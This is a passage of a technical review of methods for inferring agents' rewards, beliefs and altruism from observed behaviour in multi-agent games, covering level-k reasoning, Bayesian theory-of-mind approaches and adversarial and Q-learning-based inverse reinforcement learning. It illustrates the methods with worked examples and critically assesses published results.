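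Evidence from people suggests that the problem is common. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, analysed an experiment in which 394 students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas by choosing among ten complete strategies and reported how likely they thought others were to choose each one. A student who always defects could be at level 1, expecting others to choose at random, or at level 2, expecting them to defect, and only the reported beliefs distinguish the two.

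Even though the payoffs were known and the students reported their beliefs, 34.5% of them fitted both level 1 and level 2 in their first game. Only 14.7% fitted level 1 alone and 20.1% level 2 alone, although Gill and Rosokha had set the tolerance for errors to maximise the number of students who fitted exactly one level. By the 25th game, the share fitting only level 2 had risen to 32.7% and the share fitting only level 1 had fallen to 7.6%. An observer who pools records from different stages of people's experience may therefore mistake a change in reasoning for a difference in rewards. Levels may even change within a single encounter. In the driving data, Tian and colleagues noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the higher level at the start of a merge.

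### Agents who are still learning

If agents are still learning how to play, their behaviour may not match any equilibrium or level. An observer can instead assume only that they do reasonably well over time, again measured by regret. Here, regret is how much more reward per round, on average, an agent would have earned by always playing its best single action. An agent is a no-regret learner if its regret shrinks to zero or below, whatever the other agents do. Many standard learning algorithms have this property.

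Suppose a hunter has played Stag for 100 rounds, while its partner played Stag in 80 of them and Hare in 20. If the hunter's reward is 3 when both play Stag and 0 when their choices differ, its total is 240. Playing Hare throughout would have given it 20 times the reward for Hare-Hare, so the hunter has no regret if that reward is at most 12. This is a weak conclusion, and a reward that is the same for every outcome also produces no regret.

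*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) tested how well such assumptions work for people, using data from 108 experimental sessions in which participants played simple two-player games for 200 rounds. Noti hid one of a game's eight payoffs at a time and estimated it from the other seven and the average frequencies of play. The payoffs ranged from 0 to 22.

| Assumption | Root-mean-square error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
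|---|---|---|
| Lower regret is more likely | 2.32 | 81% |
| Players respond to a sample of opponents' actions | 2.39 | 85% |
| Players compare samples of their own payoffs | 2.59 | 85% |
| Players balance missed gains in both directions | 2.81 | 82% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |

Every alternative clearly did better than Nash equilibrium. The regret-based method, which Noti and Noam Nisan proposed in 2017, rarely made large errors, but its lead was statistically significant over only one of the other four behavioural methods. The test also avoided the problem of scale, because seven payoffs were known and the precision for quantal response equilibrium was set to the value that best fitted these same experiments.

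Average frequencies leave out the order of the actions, which can be very informative. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, use it to infer an unknown payoff rule that applies to all the agents, such as a platform's system of bonuses or a city's road tolls. They assume that each agent keeps a score for each of its actions and updates it after every round:

$$q_{i,t+1}(a_i)=(1-\alpha)\,q_{i,t}(a_i)+\alpha\,R_i(a_i,a_{-i,t}).$$

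The agent then chooses an action by applying the logit formula to these scores, but occasionally picks one at random. For any candidate rule, the observer can calculate what each agent would have earned from each action, update the scores and work out how likely the agent's next action was. The method adjusts the rule, which can be a neural network, to make the whole sequence of actions as likely as possible.

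In the stag hunt, suppose hunters react only to the last round ($\alpha=1$) and have precision 1. After the partner plays Stag, a hunter plays Stag 95.3% of the time, and the log-ratio gives an advantage of 3 for Stag. After the partner plays Hare, the hunter plays Hare 73.1% of the time, which gives an advantage of 1 for Hare. The observer therefore learns both advantages for each hunter without assuming symmetric payoffs, whereas under quantal response equilibrium it would learn only one average of the two. An observer who ignored the order of play would see each hunter play Stag 85% of the time. If it treated this as a quantal response equilibrium and knew that the payoff for Hare-Hare is 1, it would infer a payoff of about 2.2 for Stag-Stag instead of 3.

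An and Du prove that the differences in an agent's payoffs between its own actions are identifiable for every combination of the others' actions if the agent responds directly to that combination with known precision. If the precision is unknown, the differences are identifiable only up to scale. In both cases, how much the agent benefits from the others' actions remains unknown. The proof doesn't cover gradual updating of scores, which makes the inference harder in practice. With a small $\alpha$, the scores average over many rounds and barely change, so the record again provides little more than an average.

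The researchers tested the method on simulated learners. With four agents, five actions each and a random neural network as the payoff rule, it recovered payoff differences better than fitting a separate number for every joint action. For road tolls and contributions to a public good, a model with the correct formula did better still. In games with 40 to 300 agents, the errors in payoff differences stayed small, but predictions of how the agents would behave with different learning settings got worse as the games grew. The researchers measured the payoff errors in situations from held-out trajectories, so the results provide little evidence about combinations of actions that the agents avoided.

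Assuming the wrong learning settings, such as the wrong precision, led to large prediction errors in every environment. The updating rule also requires agents to know what they would have earned from actions they didn't take, and real agents may not know this. Even a perfect fit wouldn't separate the payoff rule from the agents' preferences, because a driver who avoids a road for its toll can leave the same record as one who avoids it for its noise.

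### Paying agents to reveal their rewards

An observer who can intervene can get around both the unknown learning rule and the unknown scale. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who watches a repeated game and can pay each agent for its actions. The agents may use any no-regret algorithm. If an agent values action A at 0.7 and action B at 0.3, an extra payment of 0.4 for B makes it indifferent between them.

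The principal treats the payments as moves in a zero-sum game, in which it tries to minimise the agent's total of reward and payment while the agent tries to maximise it. In the only equilibrium, the payments exactly cancel the agent's preferences, so the average payments reveal how much more the agent values one action than another. The principal can't simply raise the payment until the agent switches, because a learner that remembers earlier rounds may take a long time to react. When there are several agents, the principal also sends them signals, which let it learn about them separately.

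The number of rounds needed to learn all payoff differences to within $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and grows polynomially with the number of joint actions. This is expensive, because the minimum total payment is proportional to the minimum number of rounds. But the principal learns the rewards in units of money and doesn't have to assume a scale. This works only if a payment adds the same amount to an agent's reward regardless of what else the agent receives. Even then, different agents' rewards aren't comparable, because a rich driver and a poor one may both pay five euros for a faster route without caring about it equally.

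## Agents' beliefs about each other and concern for each other

Most of the methods so far assume that agents know a lot about each other. At an equilibrium, each agent responds correctly to what the others do, and the usual justification is that they all know each other's rewards. Level-k reasoning allows wrong predictions, but a level-2 agent still knows its partner's reward. People who work together for the first time don't know each other's rewards, so they have to infer them during the task, and they change their own behaviour as they learn.

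An agent like this has no fixed policy for the observer to estimate. Suppose a hunter has the original stag hunt payoffs and precision 1, thinks only about the current round, and believes that its partner will play Stag with probability $q$. Stag is then worth $3q$ and Hare is worth $1-q$. With $q=0.5$, the hunter plays Stag 73% of the time. Once it has seen enough of its partner to believe that $q=0.9$, it plays Stag 93% of the time, although its reward has not changed.

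If the observer knows these beliefs, the change is useful. As before, let $x$ be what the hunter gains by playing Hare instead of Stag when the partner plays Stag, and $y$ what it gains when the partner plays Hare. The log-ratios give

$$0.5\,x+0.5\,y=-1,\qquad 0.9\,x+0.1\,y=-2.6,$$

so $x=-3$ and $y=1$, the true values. But beliefs don't appear in the record, so the observer has to reconstruct them.

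### Reconstructing what teammates believed

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) proposes MIRL-ToM, a method that estimates agents' beliefs about each other before it infers any rewards. The observer lists a few reward functions, called profiles, that a teammate might plausibly have, and works out the policy that each profile implies. The observer also chooses a prior to represent what an agent believed about its teammate at the start, then updates this belief with Bayes' rule after each of the teammate's actions. The calculation is the same as the one used to infer levels of reasoning, but the probabilities now represent one agent's beliefs about another, not the observer's beliefs.

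Suppose a medic calls for help and an explorer can either come or keep searching. The medic considers two profiles equally likely: a helper, who comes with probability 0.8, and a searcher, who comes with probability 0.3. If the explorer comes, the probability that it is a helper rises to $0.4/(0.4+0.15)$, or 73%. If it comes a second time, that probability rises to 88%. The medic now expects its next call to succeed with probability $0.88\times0.8+0.12\times0.3$, about 0.74, compared with 0.55 at the start.

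The second phase applies the maximum-entropy method to each agent separately. The features include whether the agent searches a new location. The observer predicts the feature totals for a guess at the medic's weights in a new way, by simulating trajectories in which the explorer acts according to the medic's belief at each step.

The inferred weights depend on the agents' beliefs about each other. Suppose the medic has precision 1, gets a reward of 1 for searching and $v$ if a call succeeds, and calls 60% of the time. The log-ratio of the probabilities of calling and searching is 0.41, so the expected reward for calling must be 1.41. This gives $v=2.6$ if the medic thinks a call succeeds with probability 0.55, and $v=1.9$ if it thinks the probability is 0.74.

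### The search-and-rescue experiment

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rescue mission, where they knew the true rewards. A Medic and an Explorer search a grid for victims. Only the Medic can triage victims, wait or call for help. To evacuate a victim, both have to be in the same place and act at the same time. The Medic's reward puts most of its weight on evacuation, while the Explorer's puts half its weight on evacuation and splits the rest between searching and answering calls.

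The researchers generated 16 trajectories of 25 steps from agents who knew each other's rewards, then ran the inference with different assumptions about the agents' beliefs. These assumptions included the true rewards, the true rewards with all signs reversed, random behaviour, only the task-related part of the true rewards, and only the social part. The count difference in the table is the sum of the gaps between the simulated and recorded feature totals.

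| Profiles the agents consider | Medic: weight on evacuating | Medic: weight on waiting | Explorer: weight on evacuating | Explorer: weight on answering calls | Count difference, Medic | Count difference, Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True weights) | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| True only | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| True, opposite, random | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
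| Random, task, social | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The true weights give a nonzero difference because the 16 simulated trajectories vary by chance. By comparison, agents with the opposite rewards differ from the record by 30.6 and 14.8. The inferred rewards therefore reproduce the behaviour fairly well, even when the true profile isn't on the list.

They recover the rewards themselves much less well. The Medic's inferred weight on waiting is at least seven times the true weight, and its inferred weight on evacuation is less than half. Wrong beliefs can't be the reason, since the same errors appear when the Medic is certain of the Explorer's true profile. Wu and colleagues describe the weights inferred with uncertain beliefs as very close to those inferred with the true profile, but this is right only for the Medic. Going by its inferred weights, the Explorer seems not to care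 about calls in one case and to care about them more than anything else in another.

When each agent was certain that its teammate had the opposite goals, the weights never settled. This is probably because a teammate who dislikes evacuating never joins in, so no weights for the Medic can produce the roughly three evacuations per trajectory in the record, and the search keeps changing them. Wu and colleagues conclude that including opposite profiles prevents convergence, but their results support this only when agents are certain of the opposite profile. When it was one of three profiles, the Explorer's and Medic's actions soon made it improbable and the search converged.

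This failure also points to a flaw in the method. The simulated teammate behaves as the agent expects, which may differ from how it behaved in the record. If the agent was badly wrong about its teammate, even the agent's true weights may not reproduce the recorded totals. The observer could avoid this by letting the agent plan with its beliefs but simulating the teammate with the policy estimated from the record.

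In a further test, the simulated agents really were strangers, who at first considered the true, opposite and random profiles equally likely. The count difference was 2.6 for each agent, about what chance alone would produce. The paper doesn't give the inferred weights for this test.

### What the observer has to guess

MIRL-ToM is tractable because it uses the profiles in place of the teammates' unknown rewards. The Medic's problem contains only the Medic's weights, and changing those weights during the search doesn't change the Medic's beliefs. The observer can therefore compute the beliefs once and then solve one single-agent problem per agent, in parallel, without searching for a joint equilibrium.

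But the observer has to guess which profiles the agents had in mind, how likely they thought each one was, and how they learned. Wu and colleagues point out that different agents can start with different profiles and priors, which makes the model more realistic but gives the observer more to guess. Bayes' rule also can't assign any probability to a profile missing from the initial list. They suggest adding each inferred reward to the list and repeating the procedure until nothing changes, but they haven't tested this.

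A wrong guess about an agent's beliefs causes an error in the inferred reward. Suppose the hunter's belief rose from 0.5 to 0.9, as in the earlier example, but the observer thinks the hunter learns slowly and puts the later belief at 0.7. The same two frequencies then give $x=-5$ and $y=3$. The hunter now seems to care much more about the outcome, and the fit is as perfect as it was with the true beliefs.

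An observer can also try to infer the beliefs along with the rewards. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, give each agent its own reward parameters and an estimate of everyone else's. Each agent calculates a Nash equilibrium of the game it thinks it is playing and then carries out its own part. The combined behaviour need not be an equilibrium of any of these imagined games. ("Level 2" here means that the observer infers beliefs about rewards, not that agents reason two steps deep.)

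One example is a car that wants to move into a lane occupied by another. If each driver is wrong about which lane the other wants, both may drive so cautiously that neither makes progress. An observer who assumes that the drivers know each other's goals may conclude that both want to stay in their lanes. In simulations with matching beliefs, the lane change succeeded. It often still succeeded with moderate errors, though sometimes with aggressive manoeuvres. Large errors often led to deadlock.

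Khan and colleagues ran both kinds of inference as one such encounter unfolded. During the deadlock, both methods wrongly placed the drivers' targets near the middle of the road. The method that infers beliefs also wrongly inferred that each driver thought the other was heading for the middle, which would have explained the deadlock. As the encounter went on, both methods found the true target lanes, but only the one that infers beliefs could show why the drivers had got stuck. It recovered only one of the two mistaken beliefs accurately. The other belief stopped affecting its holder's driving once the cars had separated, so later observations gave no more information about it.

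The early mistake shows a more general difficulty. Khan and colleagues prove that the fitting problem is non-convex even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so a gradient search can stop at a wrong explanation. Their method doesn't need a list of profiles, but it assumes that each agent is certain of a single estimate and keeps it throughout the behaviour being fitted. Each agent also assumes that the others share its view of the game, including what its own goal is.

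The same confusion between wants and beliefs arises with a single agent. Someone who stops going to a café may have lost interest, or may think it has closed. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated pedestrians and assumes that their preferences are stable, so a recent change in habits is evidence of a changed belief. A neural network learns to separate the two from examples labelled with the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences. Such labels exist only in simulations, and the paper does not claim that behaviour alone would be enough.

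### Helping and hindering

Inferring goals by asking which ones would make an action sensible is an older idea from cognitive science, where researchers use it to model how people understand each other. In 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, extended it to goals that concern another agent. If agent $j$ wants to help or hinder agent $i$, its reward is

$$R_j(s,a_j)=\rho\,\mathbb E_{a_i}\big[R_i(s,a_i)\big]-c(s,a_j),$$

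where $c$ is the cost of its own action. A positive $\rho$ makes $j$ a helper and a negative $\rho$ makes it a hinderer. Pushing someone towards their goal, moving a boulder out of their way and stepping aside look quite different, but all of them increase $i$'s expected reward.

To compare the model with human judgement, the researchers showed 20 adults short animations of a small and a large figure in a maze and asked whether the large one was heading for a flower, heading for a tree, helping or hindering. The goal-based model's probabilities correlated with the participants' judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. For a model based on ten visual cues, such as changes in distance, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.66, although the researchers had fitted it to the same judgements. The cue-based model did better than the goal-based model for the flower and the tree.

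The model and people sometimes disagreed about whether one figure was helping another. In one animation, the large figure pushes the small one when it has almost reached the flower. People saw this as help, but the model didn't classify it that way because the small figure would probably have got there anyway and pushing takes effort. The experiment measures agreement with people, so it can't show which answer was right, and the figures had no true goals to compare with.

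### Separating altruism from self-interest

Ullman and colleagues only had to choose among four goals. The problem is harder when the observer knows neither what each agent wants for itself nor how much it cares about the others. A cook who keeps blocking the stove may like standing there or may want to annoy a colleague. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, split each agent's reward into these two parts:

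$$R_i(s,a)=u_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}u_k(s,a_k).$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s intrinsic reward (what it wants for itself) and $\lambda_i$ is its altruism. An agent with $\lambda_i=0$ is selfish, one with $\lambda_i=1$ cares as much about the others' average intrinsic reward as about its own, and one with a negative $\lambda_i$ wants the others to do badly. The game is zero-sum if every agent has $\lambda_i=-1$, and all agents have the same reward if every agent has $\lambda_i=n-1$.

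The model assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, which MIRL-ToM does not. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider the assumption reasonable for people who know each other well, and point out that behaviour would otherwise change as the agents learned. The model also assumes that each agent is equally altruistic towards all the others.

Intrinsic rewards depend only on the agent's own action and the state, so the rewards are separable in the sense discussed earlier. Agent $i$'s action can't change what the others receive in the same step, so altruism would not affect behavior in a one-shot game. It affects only how an agent influences later states, for example when a cook leaves the stove free for a colleague. The stag hunt doesn't fit this form directly, because a hunter's payoff depends on both actions. It would have to be rewritten as a two-step game, in which the next state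 records both hunters' actions and determines their payoffs.

### Why it helps to change the group

If the agents play a quantal response equilibrium with known precision, the formula for the induced decision problem becomes

$$\tfrac1\eta\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=u_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}\bar u_k(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)V_i(s')-V_i(s),$$

where $\bar u_k(s)$ is agent $k$'s average intrinsic reward in state $s$. Even an observer who knows everyone's altruism can't determine the intrinsic rewards from one group, because the state values $V_i$ are unknown, as in the single-agent case.

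The single-agent remedy is to subtract the formulas for two environments. This usually failed in games because the agent's average reward changed along with the others' behaviour. Here $u_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s own action, so it cancels. Two environments aren't necessary if the same agent works with different partners, because the partners' behaviour changes the transitions it faces.

Villin and Dimitrakakis state the requirement as a rank condition on the two groups' induced transitions. Roughly, the partners must behave differently enough that no change in the state values, other than adding a constant, could explain both records. This determines a selfish agent's intrinsic reward up to a constant. A non-selfish agent's behavior also depends on its partners' rewards, so the observer has to see every agent in two suitable groups. One extra agent is enough for this. In a two-player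 game, for example, the observer needs to see three players in all three possible pairs.

Their main theorem is that, under the same condition, the observer can also recover every agent's altruism exactly. The theorem needs exceptions, such as when the agents all want the same thing, because the condition restricts only the transitions and not the rewards. Suppose three cooks work in pairs and all want a tidy kitchen, whatever they have to do for it. If tidiness gives each of them an intrinsic reward of 2 and their altruism is 0, 0.5 and 1, their total rewards for it are 2, 3 and 4. An intrinsic reward of 1 with altruism of 1, 2 and 3 gives the same totals, and so the same behaviour in every pair. The observer therefore can't tell how much each cook wants tidiness for themselves and how much for their partner.

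The zero-sum case is another exception. If everyone has $\lambda_i=-1$, each agent's dislike of the others' gains cancels its own gain when the same function of the state is added to all the intrinsic rewards. The total rewards don't change, so this function can't be identified with any choice of groups.

### Tests with simulated agents

In practice, the observer has limited data and doesn't know the precision. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use Bayesian inference with priors on the rewards, the altruism and the precision. Their preferred method first samples joint policies that could have produced the record, then searches for rewards under which each agent's policy is close to a logit response to the others' policies. This avoids calculating an equilibrium for every candidate reward. They say the method needs no assumption about rationality, but it still favours rewards that put the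 agents near a quantal response equilibrium.

The researchers tested it on random games with 512 states. Four agents played three at a time, forming four different groups. With the same total amount of data, observing all four groups instead of one cut the error in estimated altruism by a factor of 15 and the error in estimated intrinsic rewards by a factor of seven. A slower method, which does calculate the equilibria, was nearly as accurate with one group as with four. In theory, data from one group can't determine the rewards, so the prior must have supplied the missing information. In a separate test with a prior close to uniform, both methods did no better than random guessing at inferring intrinsic rewards.

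The other test was a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Three chefs with slightly negative altruism work in pairs. One gets its intrinsic reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. After inferring the rewards, the researchers replaced one chef with an artificial partner that used the inferred intrinsic rewards and any level of altruism they chose. They then compared the remaining chef's performance with what it would have been if the partner had known the true rewards. In the table, 1 is the error expected from random guessing.

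| Method | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the chef's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Bayesian, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Inverse Q-learning, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the chefs' behaviour | – | – | 0.548 |

The low errors in altruism are less impressive than they look, because the true values all lay between −0.25 and 0, while the methods allowed anything from −5 to 5. If random guessing covers that whole range, always answering zero would have given an error of about 0.0025, lower than that of every method in the table.

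The effect on welfare is better evidence that the separation works. With the rewards from inverse Q-learning, making the artificial partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made it worse off. If some of a chef's spite ends up in its inferred intrinsic reward, a partner that tries to help will promote the wrong outcomes. The Bayesian method with three pairs avoided this, although its data included no altruistic behaviour. But the simulated chefs fitted the model exactly, because they knew each other's wishes, played an equilibrium and never changed how altruistic they were.

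### Concern that depends on beliefs

Real agents may not care equally about everyone. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that values another agent's payoff in proportion to the probability it assigns to that agent also being a Reciprocator. Suppose it can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3. If it believes with probability $b$ that the partner is a Reciprocator, it values giving at $3b-1$. It starts with $b=0.5$, so it gives, and it stops once $b$ falls below a third. In evolutionary simulations, such agents sustained cooperation in a wider range of games than fixed strategies like tit-for-tat.

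Reciprocators would be hard for an observer to interpret. If Alice refuses to give after Bob has refused, she may be selfish, or she may be a Reciprocator who has concluded that Bob isn't one. To tell which, the observer needs to know what Alice believed about Bob, which depends on what she thought Bob believed about her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that earlier models with an outside observer left out the case where agents are learning about each other.

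Villin and Dimitrakakis separate altruism from intrinsic reward by observing an agent with different partners. This could then mislead the observer, because the method assumes that Alice is equally altruistic in both groups. If she gives to Carol but not to Bob, the observer has to attribute the difference to something else, such as what the three of them want for themselves.

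## Learning rewards from trajectories in large games

Most of the methods described so far need a complete list of states, known transition probabilities or a new equilibrium calculation for every candidate reward. These requirements are impractical when a state consists of several agents' positions and speeds. In such games, researchers represent rewards and policies as neural networks and fit them to recorded trajectories.

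Maximum-entropy inference is difficult in large games because computing the probability of a recorded trajectory under a candidate reward requires a sum over every trajectory that could have happened. Adversarial methods avoid this sum by generating their own trajectories and training a classifier to tell them apart from the recorded ones. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) brought this approach to Markov games in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Later work usually uses their method, MA-AIRL, as a baseline.

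### How a classifier can contain a reward

MA-AIRL trains a policy and a classifier for each agent. The classifier estimates the probability $D_i$ that a given step came from the demonstrators, and the policy learns to produce steps with a high $D_i$. MA-GAIL, an imitation method from 2018, works the same way. It copies behaviour well, but once the copy is perfect, the classifier outputs 50% for every step. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (2020) points out that this output is useless as a reward.

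MA-AIRL solves this by giving the classifier a particular form:

$$D_i=\frac{\exp f_i(s,a,s')}{\exp f_i(s,a,s')+\pi_i(a_i\mid s)},\qquad f_i(s,a,s')=g_i(s,a)+\gamma\Phi_i(s')-\Phi_i(s).$$

The policy is trained to maximise $\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)$, which equals $f_i-\log\pi_i$, the learned score plus a bonus for randomising. Once the policy matches the demonstrators, $D_i$ is still 50% everywhere, but this now requires $f_i=\log\pi_i$. If the demonstrators choose one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the scores are −0.22 and −1.61. The difference, 1.39, is how much more the agent values the first action at precision 1.

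The score is the action value minus the state value, so the observer must still extract the reward from it. If the potential $\Phi_i$ equals the state value, then $g_i$ is the reward. Yu and colleagues cite a single-agent result that splitting the score into $g_i$ and a potential term recovers the reward up to a constant "under suitable assumptions". The assumptions matter because if $g_i$ can depend on the action, it can offset any change in the potential. In the earlier example with states X and Y, the original and shaped rewards produce the same score when each is paired with its own potential. The split can work if $g_i$ depends only on the state, which rules out most shaping terms, but in MA-AIRL's algorithm $g_i$ also depends on the agent's action.

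### Agents who respond in turn

To fit rewards by maximum likelihood, Yu and colleagues needed a solution concept that assigns a probability to each joint action. Quantal response equilibrium defines the policies only implicitly, as the solution to a set of equations, so Yu and colleagues propose the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium instead. In a one-shot game, the agents start with arbitrary actions and then update them one at a time, each applying the logit formula to its own payoffs given the others' current actions. The equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions, which is unique at any finite precision. In a Markov game, the same process runs at each time step, working backward from the last, with action values in place of payoffs.

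In the original stag hunt with precision 1, both hunters choose stag 81% of the time, both choose hare 11%, and they choose differently 8%. In the quantal response equilibrium, where they choose independently, both choose hare less than 1% of the time.

The long-run distribution usually has no simple formula. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the probability of a joint action with a pseudolikelihood, the product of each agent's probability given the others' actions:

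$$\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid a_{-i},s).$$

Each factor contains only one agent's reward, so the problem splits into one problem per agent. This approach also seems to reveal much more about rewards than quantal response equilibrium does. The log-ratios give a hunter's payoff difference for each of the partner's actions, rather than only an average over them, as they did for the earlier hunters who reacted to their partner's last action.

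The extra information comes entirely from the correlation between the hunters' actions. Zhang and colleagues object that agents moving simultaneously can't respond to actions they haven't seen. If the hunters choose independently, as in the quantal response equilibrium, each plays Stag 94% of the time whatever the partner does. The pseudolikelihood would then imply that Stag is better by 2.76 against either action, which misses the reason for coordinating. MA-AIRL's practical version departs from the theory here by using policies that depend only on the state.

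Yu and colleagues also state a theorem that, with enough data, maximising the pseudolikelihood gives the same answer as maximising the full likelihood. This holds when the agents' conditional probabilities all belong to one joint distribution, for example when the agents share a reward. They acknowledge that the probabilities are otherwise only approximately consistent, but in competitive games the discrepancy can be large. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At precision 1, each player picks the winning side 88% of the time on its turn. If player 2 always moves last in each round, the coins differ in 88% of the final pairs, so player 1 seems to want them to differ. If the order is random, the coins match half the time and both players seem indifferent.

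### What MA-AIRL recovered

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents moving in a plane. In the navigation task, three agents have to reach three landmarks. In the communication task, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. The third task is a version of Keep-Away. The demonstrators had learned from the true rewards, and each method received 200 episodes of 50 steps. The correlations in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* are between inferred and true rewards, averaged here over the agents:

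| Task | Return, demonstrators | Return, MA-GAIL | Return, MA-AIRL | Reward correlation, MA-GAIL | Reward correlation, MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −43.2 | −52.8 | −47.5 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Communication | −12.71 | −12.81 | −12.73 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Keep-Away | −6.80 | −6.98 | −6.79 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

For Keep-Away, the returns are for the agent trying to reach the landmark, playing against the demonstrators' adversary. In the navigation task, the correlation for MA-GAIL started high and fell sharply during training, as expected from the argument about its classifier. Both methods imitate well compared with random policies, which scored −391 in navigation and −126 in communication.

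One result suggests that the demonstrators' adversary wasn't playing a best response. MA-AIRL's adversary held the demonstrators' agent to −7.37, whereas their own adversary allowed it −6.80, though the difference is less than twice the reported spread between runs. MA-AIRL allows for random mistakes by the demonstrators, but not for a systematic failure to find better play.

Researchers have built many methods on MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists versions that handle more agents by using attention, share parameters between agents, or run in a distributed way.

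### Players who fall short of equilibrium

Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, deal with systematic mistakes in zero-sum games. They argue that hardly anyone believes Go players or sports teams have found a Nash equilibrium. Their method looks for a reward $R$ under which the demonstrators do almost as well as equilibrium players would. If $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium under $R$ and $\pi^E$ is the demonstrators' joint policy, the method minimises

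$$\mathbb E_s\Big[V_1^{(\pi_1^*,\,\pi_2^E)}(s)-V_1^{(\pi_1^E,\,\pi_2^*)}(s)\Big].$$

Wang and Klabjan's algorithm alternates between finding an equilibrium for the current reward and adjusting the reward to reduce a difference. This difference is what player 1 earns when only player 1 follows the equilibrium, minus what it earns when only player 2 does. A penalty rules out the all-zero reward. To find the equilibrium, one network learns to exploit the other, which then adapts. Wang and Klabjan prove that this search for an equilibrium has no local optima to get stuck in when there is a separate entry for every state and action.

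The difference is zero at an exact equilibrium, but it can also be zero for poor play. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, which earns zero on average against a player who always shows rock. Two players who always show rock would therefore have a difference of zero, although either could win every round by switching to paper. This tolerance is useful if the demonstrators are bad at the game, but it also means that their play does little to rule out wrong rewards when the equilibrium is mixed.

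The test was a chasing game in which two predators pursue two prey on a grid of 25 squares. At each step, the predators lose points equal to the number of squares between the more isolated prey and its nearest predator. The game has 390,625 states, and each team has 25 combinations of moves. One of the older methods would have to solve a quadratic programme with about 400,000 variables and 20 million constraints. The demonstrators played an equilibrium, except that each animal made a wrong move 10% of the time. From 32,000 recordings of ten steps each, the method learned a reward that correlated strongly with the true one, and its policies performed about as well as the equilibrium. The method had to know the transition probabilities. The demonstrators' mistakes were random, so the test doesn't cover players who share a misconception about the game.

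### Learning action values without a classifier

Adversarial training is slow and can be unstable. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid it with a method called MAMQL. It extends IQ-Learn, a single-agent method that learns action values first and works out everything else from them. The logit formula turns the values into a policy, and the Bellman equation turns them into a reward. In MAMQL, each agent's action values are averages over the other agents' policies, so the reward is an average too:

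$$\hat r_i(s,a_i)=\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V_i(s')\mid s,a_i\big].$$

Training minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[V_i(s_0)\big]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\hat r_i(s,a_i)-\tfrac14\,\hat r_i(s,a_i)^2\Big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the record and $s_0$ a starting state. The formula becomes clearer after some rearranging. Apart from the squared term, the future values cancel along each trajectory, and at precision 1 only the average of $-\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ over the record remains. Minimising this makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The squared term favours small rewards. Because potential shaping leaves all the probabilities unchanged, the squared term alone chooses among the shaped versions of a reward, which makes the choice a convention, like the margin and entropy rules of the earlier methods.

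MAMQL then trains another network to represent a reward for joint actions, so that the average of this reward over the other agents' policies matches $\hat r_i$. Many joint rewards have the same average, as under quantal response equilibrium, so regularisation determines which of them the network learns.

The researchers compared the methods in three games. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point, or get 6 for standing on purple gems at the same time. The others were *Overcooked* and an intersection where four cars gain 2 for arriving and lose 4 for crashing. The table shows average returns:

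| Method | Gems, per agent | *Overcooked* | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.4 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Copying each agent's actions | 4.5 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.7 | 0 | −1.14 |
| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.0 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.1 | 13.2 | 1.71 |

MAMQL earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrators in two games and about half as much in *Overcooked*. It needed 4,000 to 13,000 training episodes, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for the next best method. MA-AIRL did worse than plain copying in two of the games, which reflects the difficulty of tuning adversarial training as much as the theory behind it.

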